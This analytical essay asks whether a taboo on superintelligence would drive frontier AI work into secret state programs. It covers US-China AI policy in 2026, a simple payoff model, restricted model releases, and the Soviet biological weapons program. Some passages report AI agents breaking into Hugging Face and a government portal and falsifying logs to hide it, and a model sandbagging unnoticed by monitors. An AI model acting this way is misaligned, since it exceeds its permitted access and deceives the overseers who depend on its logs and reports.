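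A taboo might make threats of sabotage more credible, because attacking a project that most of the world considered disgraceful would do the attacker less diplomatic harm. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect disapproval to work alone. They reject a voluntary halt at a danger threshold because militaries want the very capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so it would carry on too. They think even a treaty would fail without verification and the threat of force. A taboo alone provides neither, so their paper supports the displacement objection at least as much as the hope of restraint.

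### What governments say they fear

American officials mostly describe China as the danger. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, and Trump refused. He sees AI as a contest with China, and he and his allies dismissed the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It would be very hard for a taboo to restrain a government that thinks this way.

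At the September meeting, the United States and China did agree to talk about risk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. China announced the same things but called the dialogue the "AI Dialogue". The names differed because Trump had decided that all AI should be called super intelligence. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

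This renaming is awkward for anyone who wants a taboo, because campaigners are trying to make superintelligence disreputable while the American government uses the word for every kind of AI, including products that millions of people like. In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States was proud to be "the world leader in superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

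Recent accidents have made it hard for governments to deny that some loss of control over AI has occurred. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a similar break-in would be a likely reason to use the new US-China channel. Such a channel is useful, but it assumes that both countries will keep building systems that could cause these incidents.

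The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 produced the closest thing to a shared fear. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds the Chinese state news agency's account that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". This understanding, like the early nuclear taboo, concerns use. It would not prevent an accident during development, because a system that escaped its developers would act without military authorization.

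BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the outcome in more ambitious terms, but Trump said the same day that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements".

Chinese officials talk more readily than American officials about governance and control, but that does not show that they fear AI more. In July, Xi urged other countries to take advantage of open-source AI, and he has since proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals make more sense from a leader who is behind and wants allies than from one who thinks advanced AI might soon destroy the state that built it.

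In early December, American policy still put leadership in AI first. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, describes a meeting between AI companies and the government's new Super Intelligence Force, whose task is to keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the force. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to iDNES.cz, Trump does not share the fear that AI might escape human control.

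Congress may be more open to that fear. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that growing public concern and sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. If officials come to share their society's beliefs, it would be through public concern and elections like these. However, the proposals closest to passing include tighter controls on AI chip exports, which would mainly restrain China. Lawmakers were negotiating to add these controls to a defense bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

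Leaders' public statements don't always reveal their private beliefs, since a leader bargaining with a rival has reasons not to sound frightened. But both governments have acted in line with their statements. They agreed to warn each other about accidents while competing for the lead, and neither has proposed to stop.

### When fear would change the choice

A taboo binds a government only if the government fears the technology more than it fears a rival having it. A simple model shows how much more. Two states each decide whether to abstain or to build superintelligence in secret. If neither builds, both score 0. If only one builds and it keeps control, it gains 40 and the other loses 60. If any program escapes control, both lose 100. If both build and both keep control, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each loses 10 on average.

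Let *p* be officials' estimate of the chance that a program escapes, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. A state that builds alone can expect 40*q* − 100*p*. A state that abstains while its rival builds can expect −60*q* − 100*p*. If both build, each can expect −10*q*² − 100(1 − *q*²), because either program could escape.

| Believed chance of losing control | If the rival abstains: abstain / build | If the rival builds: abstain / build | Better choice |
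|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 / 26 | −64 / −27 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 40% | 0 / −16 | −76 / −68 | Do what the rival does |
| 70% | 0 / −58 | −88 / −92 | Abstain, whatever the rival does |

With these scores, a government would cheat on a taboo below about 29 percent, even if it knew that its rival was honoring it. Above about 56 percent, it would abstain even if it knew that its rival was cheating, so the taboo would need no enforcement. Between the two, each government would prefer that nobody built but would build if it thought the other was building, so inspection could keep both from building by showing each that the other had stopped.

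The scores are invented, and changing them moves the thresholds a lot. Suppose officials think losing to a rival is as bad as losing control, as in "Better dead than Red", and score both at −100. Then building is better whenever the rival builds, however likely they think an escape is, so a bare taboo is never enough. If they instead score human extinction at −1,000 and leave the other scores alone, they would abstain whatever the rival did once they put the chance of escape above about 5 percent. This is roughly why Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to move governments.

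Sabotage changes the table less than one might expect. In the 10 percent row, a government gains 26 by building secretly while its rival abstains. If it would lose 20 when its project is wrecked, the threat deters it only when the chance that sabotage succeeds exceeds about 57 percent. The earlier example assumed a chance of one in four, which is far too low.

Abstaining alone might hurt the leading country less than it does in the model, at least at first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. A slower American industry would give them less to copy, so the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. Stopping altogether is riskier. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest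 Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China then kept going, American officials would have to decide whether to keep abstaining.

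## The case that frontier work is becoming secret without a taboo

Critics who argue that a taboo would push frontier AI development into secret state programs compare it with an open industry, in which companies publish their work and sell their best models to almost anyone. The industry was already less open than that in March 2023, when OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. It became less open still in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a leading model, or its most dangerous abilities, from the general public, and the federal government moved closer to the companies. If frontier work is becoming secret anyway, a taboo would cause less of the secrecy than these critics suppose.

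### Models that companies kept back in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it would not put the model on general sale. Its tests had shown that Mythos could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write working attacks on them, without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and risks, was the company's first for a model that the public could not buy. Anthropic gave access to participants in a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and they could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organizations.

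Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. They received it after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos from the public. The restriction was therefore the company's choice, and different managers could have sold the model to everyone or offered it to a single government.

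The restriction loosened within months. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's goal of letting its users deploy models of this class at scale once it had better safeguards. He thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. The public has been able to buy Claude Fable 5.1 since September 1. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial personal page on mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, and that only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.1.

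OpenAI gave users different levels of access to the same model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical, the highest level on its own cyber risk scale. Such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would have it within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Everyone else got a version with stronger refusals. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the previous model.

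OpenAI's mathematics results come closer to secrecy. On September 8, five days after releasing Astra, its best public model, OpenAI published a proof produced by a stronger model that was not for sale. The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system, and Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, quotes the company's reference to a "step change in performance" in its internal model. Agents reached the proof in about 88 hours, and OpenAI then spent 17 hours using Astra to turn it into code that a computer can check.

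On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. An advisory group set up by OpenAI wanted companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results. OpenAI published the average computing used but withheld the prompts and the figures for individual problems, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims that a single agent had solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others could repeat the results with the model. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but gave no date.

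Later that month, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the complaints that followed. In November, the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of code that verify the logic. The written proof stayed private, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that nobody had explained why. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the result does not meet the requirements of the official prize problem. It also reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct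 a written proof from it.

OpenAI could withhold its model, but advertising the model's results revealed how strong it was. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the news that the company had something better than its products, while a secret state program would have no reason to publish its proofs.

### How far the government has moved in

The government has become involved most clearly by using commercial models for classified work. Besides the Pentagon agreements of May 2026, OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories were to share it. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models adapted for national security customers that refused less often when handling classified material. Government organizations were also among the outside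 groups that tested Mythos Preview. In each case, a company trained the model and then provided it to the government.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, kept that division. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Under the accord, the companies would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

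The accord is voluntary, though its text says that laws might later require the same steps. It creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four commitments classifies any work or gives the government control of a model. If the companies keep their promise to hire auditors, slightly more people will see inside the laboratories, but those auditors would report to the board, not to the public.

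Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites the Wall Street Journal's account of its charter, under which the force will review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses under powers the government already has. The force is not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains, although the choice of Clayton as leader might suggest something secret because he also oversees the country's spy agencies. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) prints the announcement, which also names the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

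The force also has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Any larger role was therefore undecided in December 2026. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who believes that and already runs agencies that work in secret would be a plausible sponsor for a hidden program.

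Officials have publicly acknowledged buying models, testing them and coordinating policy. This is weak evidence about whether a classified program is training its own frontier model, because a government with such a program would try to keep it secret.

### The "Manhattan Project" that people proposed in 2024

Some people had expected the government to go much further. The best-known forecast was *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

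His argument relied heavily on security. He thought the laboratories guarded their methods so badly that China could steal them, and that a private company could not protect itself from a determined state without government help. He also thought it absurd that the United States would let a start-up develop superintelligence on its own. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a relationship like Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon, rather than have soldiers seize their laboratories. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site.

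In this forecast, frontier work becomes secret without any stigma, because its success leads officials to see it as too valuable and too dangerous to leave exposed. If Aschenbrenner was right, the open industry that proponents of the displacement objection want to preserve had only a few years left anyway.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission proposed using procurement tools. Congress would authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give the project's supplies the highest priority rating for defense orders. Such a program could have been classified, though the recommendation did not depend on secrecy.

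Congress did not set up the program in the following year. The defense law it passed in December 2025 asked for much less, a Pentagon steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. Private investors kept paying for large data centers. In January 2025, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers.

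In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The program uses federal supercomputers and scientific data to train scientific models and build AI agents that speed up research. But Trump announced it publicly, and its declared purpose is scientific discovery in areas such as energy and materials, so it is neither secret nor a replacement for the companies' frontier work.

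Hendrycks and colleagues opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because it would invite the sabotage they predict. Aschenbrenner's forecast still had at least a year left in December 2026. He was right that officials would talk about AI as a race that one country wins. At the September signing, Trump told the executives that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". So far, though, the state has mostly acted as a customer, and the companies still own the models.

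### Restricted models are not hidden ones

The restrictions of 2026 look less like secrecy when one considers what outsiders learned. The system card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages, though almost nobody could buy the model. It includes bad news, such as problems Anthropic found in its own safety processes and a warning that the model's rare misbehavior "can be very concerning". In August, OpenAI told the public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level, one day after concluding that it could not rule this out.

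OpenAI has also published weaknesses in its model that a government running a secret program would have kept from its rivals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

This openness has limits. The Mythos system card covers training data in about a page of generalities, and outside groups tested the model because Anthropic gave them access. OpenAI's mathematics model is the hardest case, because the public knows it exists but can judge its abilities only from what OpenAI chooses to publish. Openness also varies across the industry, since Amazon released its open model while OpenAI was still withholding its mathematics model.

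Frontier work in 2026 is therefore better described as restricted than secret. That matters for the objection, because a taboo could end even this partial openness. Companies publish safety reports partly because customers, investors, staff and regulators want reassurance. Anthropic could have said much less about a model it was not selling, but it thought documenting the model was important. If a taboo drove away its customers and investors, and a defense ministry became the only buyer, the team that built Mythos would still have to write a safety report, but the public would probably never read it and outside testers would need security clearances.

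### How much secrecy a taboo would add

Critics of a taboo often describe the risk of secret state programs with one and leave out the risk without one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of some government running a secret frontier program within ten years is 30 percent without a taboo and 45 percent with one. The critics are right that the danger is real, but the taboo adds only 15 points to it. The evidence from 2026 raises the chance without a taboo, because officials are now closer to the companies and more convinced that they are in a race. It raises it only a little, because the models that companies held back were not state programs.

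The same trend would make it easier for a taboo to push frontier work into secret state programs. The Pentagon already has commercial models on its classified networks, and companies have learned to restrict a model to a few dozen trusted organizations. A government that wanted to take over a disgraced laboratory would have less to build than it would have had in 2023. The trend therefore reduces the share of future secrecy that a taboo would cause, but it also means a taboo could cause that secrecy sooner.

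A taboo could also reduce openness without moving any work into secret programs. If it shut down the AI companies, the public would lose their system cards and products, which are the public's best guide to what a secret program might be able to do.

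## The Soviet biological weapons program under a treaty that banned it

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then spent about 20 years running the largest biological weapons program any country has had. This is the obvious precedent for people who expect governments to ignore an AI taboo, since a superpower disregarded both a strong stigma and an explicit treaty. But the program was already 44 years old at the signing, and the leadership had already decided to expand it.

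### Four decades without a ban

Between 1904 and 1921, Russian armies fought three wars in which disease caused more casualties than weapons did, so Soviet commanders knew how badly an epidemic could hurt an army. In 1928 a military council secretly ordered work on both biological weapons and defenses against them, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress that no other country had such a program at the time. Zilinskas and Leitenberg had spent about a decade on a 900-page history of the Soviet program, published in 2012, that drew on interviews with about a dozen of the program's former scientists.

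No treaty yet banned possessing biological weapons, and according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Moscow read the Geneva Protocol's ban on use as a promise not to use them first. Soviet leaders still preferred not to mention the program. In 1938 the defense chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that if an enemy used gas or germs, the Soviet Union was fully prepared to do the same on the enemy's soil. Others in the Kremlin thought this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only ruthless capitalist states had such weapons. The taboo on use was enough to make the government hide its weapons more than 30 years before a treaty banned possessing them.

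The taboo had even less effect on recruitment. In the late 1930s, Stalin's secret police arrested many microbiologists and put some to work in prison laboratories. Several willingly continued working there after their release. Miller expects disgrace to keep talented people out of AI, but a dictatorship can conscript scientists who disapprove of the work.

By the late 1960s the program had stalled. Most of the Defense Ministry's top officials thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because until 1964 the country's leaders had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the program, claimed that the military command considered closing it. If he was right, the Soviet Union considered giving up biological weapons when it faced no ban, because they seemed useless.

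### Ovchinnikov's pitch

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did more than anyone else to revive the program, although several former Soviet scientists said that weapons did not interest him. He was a rising member of the Communist Party and, in the early 1970s, one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. He had probably learned from his many contacts in the West that biologists there were finding ways to move genes between organisms, a field in which Soviet laboratories were far behind.

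Ovchinnikov sought money for biology by offering the army a weapon. Vladimir Pasechnik, who later directed one of the program's institutes, said that Ovchinnikov had written to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. The letter reportedly called genetic engineering vital to national defense and asked for the kind of commitment that had produced the Soviet atomic bomb. Pasechnik had not read the letter but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine.

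CISSM (2013), the University of Maryland research center where Leitenberg works, names four scientists behind the appeal and calls their motive parochial, since they were competing for research money. American geneticists could get large sums without promising weapons, and one of the four, Aleksandr Baev, later recalled how struck he had been that the US Congress had put $10 million into genetics in its 1971 budget.

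Ovchinnikov's ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the program since the 1950s. Smirnov had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless, and genetic engineering gave him an argument. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Defense Ministry, so few people outside the ministry could object. Zilinskas dates the decision to rebuild the program to between 1969 and 1971, while Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval at the very end of 1971. According to CISSM, the ministry that was to receive the new weapons was unenthusiastic about them and partly kept to its older methods.

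Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, the year its leaders approved the expansion. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, although its leaders had been preparing to violate the treaty since before they signed it.

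### A civilian cover

The government created Biopreparat to employ the civilian scientists the new program needed. Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate, the part of the military's General Staff that ran the weapons program, but it looked like a civilian organization in the Soviet biotechnology industry, which made medicines and food supplements. Its sites and those of the Defense, Agriculture and Health ministries formed a network of 40 to 50 research and production facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, puts the staff at 65,000. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution took part.

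The program had more than one cover story. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 percent of its work. Staff whom the security service trusted a little more heard that the purpose was defense against an enemy's germs. Only a few people officially knew that the work was for weapons. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Domaradskij thought the rest must have guessed, since the purpose was clear even to the least experienced recruit.

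Scientists in the program's military institutes knew of the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating and that their job was to defend the motherland. Scientists in Biopreparat, the other part of the program, have claimed that nobody told them about the treaty, and stigma has little effect on people who do not know that the rest of the world has condemned their work. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that set out what it banned.

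A government would find it much harder to hide an AI taboo from its own researchers, who read foreign papers. But it could still tell them that the enemy was cheating, and without inspections they would have no good way to check.

### Denial, admission and a failed agreement

Soviet officials lied about the program for years, including after a 1979 anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The leadership is first known to have responded to pressure in November 1986, when the Politburo under Mikhail Gorbachev discussed the program because negotiations on a separate chemical weapons treaty were likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles within about 18 months and keep the rest of the program. The military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and the advanced research never stopped.

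In October 1989, Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the program to British and American officials. The two governments protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990 and raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times over the next year or so. Gorbachev denied that the program existed, but in Leitenberg's judgment, Politburo documents show with absolute certainty that he knew about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal records in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up and decided to continue it.

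Few people in Moscow knew enough to argue. According to CISSM, only four officials knew everything: Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the arms industry. The Foreign Ministry had to defend a story it had not written. When Alibek delivered the draft reply to the first Western protest, a deputy foreign minister said he knew none of it was true. Military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev, who was losing control of the country as food ran short and several republics demanded independence.

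The British and American governments protested privately. They told Soviet officials that they wanted to settle the matter quietly, and they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further. The choice was understandable, but it meant that Soviet leaders faced very little public shame at a time when foreign governments had an inside witness. The episode is some evidence about the effects of private protest, but it is a poor test of how public disgrace might have affected a government that depended on Western goodwill.

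After the Soviet Union collapsed, American pressure forced Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, to admit in 1992 that the program had existed. That April he decreed its end. He also promised to dismiss the officials who had run it, but he never did, and some of them had advised him to continue the program. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia admitted the violation and promised access to its military biological sites.

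British and American experts visited some Russian sites, and Western money to convert Biopreparat sites to civilian work gave outsiders access to them, but the military laboratories stayed closed. Visits under the statement had to be reciprocal, and Russian negotiators used this to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also wanted both sides to settle definitions and procedures before anyone visited a military site. The talks had collapsed by 1996.

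David Franz, an American participant, later put part of the blame on his own side. He told the Virtual Biosecurity Center in a 2011 interview that the Americans had tried to force Russian laboratory heads to admit wrongdoing, when they might have done better to send more scientists and treat it as a common problem. The more stigmatized an activity is, the more its former practitioners lose by confessing, and inspectors often need confessions to learn what to look for. Russia has since withdrawn even Yeltsin's admission, and its official position since Vladimir Putin came to power has been that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

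### Six reasons, most of them inferred

The decisions of 1969 to 1971 are still secret, so Zilinskas had to infer the leaders' reasons from interviews, memoirs and what historians know about how the Soviet military bought weapons. He names six:

- The old program, however unproductive, gave its advocates an institution to build on.
- The civilian biotechnology industry offered a convincing cover.
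- Influential scientists wanted the money and used the military argument to get it.
- The armed forces tended to want any new technology that the West had, and they had ample funds.
- Military planners thought the weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
- The program would probably stay secret.

The hope of winning a war is the Soviet motive most relevant to the comparison with superintelligence. Around 1970 the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union had recently fought China along their border. Zilinskas says planners saw modern biological weapons as a "potentially decisive factor" against both countries. The advantage depended on secrecy, because an enemy that did not know the weapons existed would not have prepared a defense.

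The evidence for a definite Soviet plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with epidemics among the survivors is weaker than Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) suggests. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had no access to war plans and were repeating what military colleagues had told them or guessing. Leitenberg also concludes that the weapons the Soviet Union built could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets.

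CISSM's slides raise the possibility that the program was military procurement running out of control, with huge research and production but no clear idea of how to use the result. Even so, it lasted two decades. Officials will keep funding a supposedly decisive weapon for a long time without proof, and superintelligence is easier to imagine as decisive than a disease is.

Soviet officials also claimed not to believe that the United States had stopped. President Nixon had ended the American program in November 1969, and reporters watched as the army disposed of its weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former weapons center that the Americans were turning over to cancer research, and complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet program that American work continued, but never showed them evidence.

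Some of this disbelief was probably manufactured. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known the Americans had given up their program. But Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals obtain money. Smirnov could argue that Washington had moved the work into companies and universities, and empty army laboratories could not disprove this. A country that gave up frontier AI would have the same difficulty proving it, because if it opened one data center to visitors, its rivals would ask about the others.

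Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter an attack, so the Soviet Union gave up one of the usual benefits of weapons of mass destruction. It accepted this partly because the treaty contained no inspections that might expose the program.

### Whether American deception made it worse

American deception gave Soviet leaders some encouragement to disbelieve Nixon. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing to develop biological weapons. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether US intelligence had been too clever.

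In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a Soviet belief in a hidden American program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. But two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the deception strengthened a belief that Soviet leaders would have acted on anyway.

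Leitenberg found that Central Committee papers never mention the deception and that the former officials and scientists he interviewed had not heard of it. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, about 15 years after the decision, and most of the scientists lacked the clearance to know what intelligence the leaders had seen. The timing, however, fits the suspicion that the deception mattered, because the false reports arrived in the two years when the leaders were deciding.

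There is also evidence that Soviet leaders believed in a large American program before they were deceived about a continuing one. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 in which they described a large and successful American effort and called for matching preparations. The American program was real at that time, before Nixon's announcement. The false reports reinforced the belief that it still existed, which probably made the decision easier to defend rather than causing it.

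Leitenberg and Zilinskas say in their book that they could not determine why the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons or whom it meant to attack. The six factors are therefore an informed reconstruction, and anyone who cites the case as proof of a particular motive, such as fear, ambition or bureaucratic habit, is claiming more than Leitenberg and Zilinskas do.

### Why the United States stopped

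The United States faced the same stigma as the Soviet Union but gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons had little military use because they were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons did not need them for deterrence. Nixon reportedly told an aide that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so poorer countries might copy an American program, which gave the United States a reason to want nobody to have them.

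Public pressure helped end the American biological weapons program. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Congress held hearings, and opponents of the Vietnam War were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, lobbied the White House to end the biological program. Nixon said publicly that the weapons had "potentially uncontrollable consequences". Campaigners now make a similar argument about superintelligence.

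On the same day that he renounced biological weapons, Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile because the military thought it needed the weapons to deter the Soviet Union. The taboo against gas was at least as old and as strong as the taboo against germs, which suggests that he treated the two differently mainly because the military found chemical weapons more useful. Stigma may have made it easier to give up biological weapons, which the generals hardly wanted, but it was not enough to eliminate the chemical stockpile.

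In the late 1960s, Soviet generals were coming to the same view of biological weapons. In Washington, scientists with outside funding argued publicly for closing the program. The most influential scientists in Moscow wanted money that they thought only the military would provide, and their critics had no public forum. American openness also helped with compliance, as when a Senate committee revealed in 1975 that CIA employees had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order.

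The American precedent offers only modest hope for an AI taboo. The Pentagon already considers frontier AI useful, as it did chemical weapons in 1969, and buys more of it every year. A government could still decide that superintelligence, unlike today's models, would be as uncontrollable as Nixon said germ weapons were.

### What the treaty changed

The Soviet biological weapons program was already secret, and the leaders approved its expansion before they signed the treaty, so the treaty did not drive it underground. The case supports the claim that a determined government will continue a hidden program despite a taboo and a treaty without inspections. It does not show that the taboo created the program, or that the program would have been smaller without the taboo.

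Some work did move from open to hidden institutions, because Biopreparat drew biologists out of civilian science with money and equipment. They weren't escaping disgrace, but this part of the story should still worry advocates of an AI taboo most. Soviet civilian biology was short of money because of the state's priorities and Lysenko's legacy, and a taboo that frightened off investors could leave AI researchers with a similar shortage. Some would go into other work. Others, who loved their field but had no civilian funding, would have the same reason Ovchinnikov had to tell a defense ministry that their research was vital to national security.

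Restraint by other countries may also have made cheating more attractive. CISSM lists the end of the American program among the likely Soviet motives, because it gave the Soviets a chance to gain an advantage that nobody else would have. But the Americans had stopped on their own in 1969, so that chance would have existed without the treaty.

The effect on secrecy is clearer. Zilinskas says that Soviet officials classified the biological program more highly than their nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. The Soviet Union was proud of its nuclear weapons and kept their details secret, but it could not acknowledge the biological program at all. From 1969 to 1971, very few civilian officials or military officers had the special clearance. Later in the 1970s, foreign ministry diplomats defended the country's compliance to other governments without the power to check whether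 it was complying.

This secrecy probably kept out people who might have opposed the expansion. In the late 1960s, officers who thought the weapons useless had nearly closed the program. The Central Committee's defense industry department and the Military-Industrial Commission normally helped decide what weapons to build, but they had no part in this decision. The commission later became important in running the program. Zilinskas attributes their exclusion to how strictly the Soviets compartmentalized secrets and to the unfamiliar technology, and does not directly blame the coming ban. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that the program's illegality reduced opposition to it.

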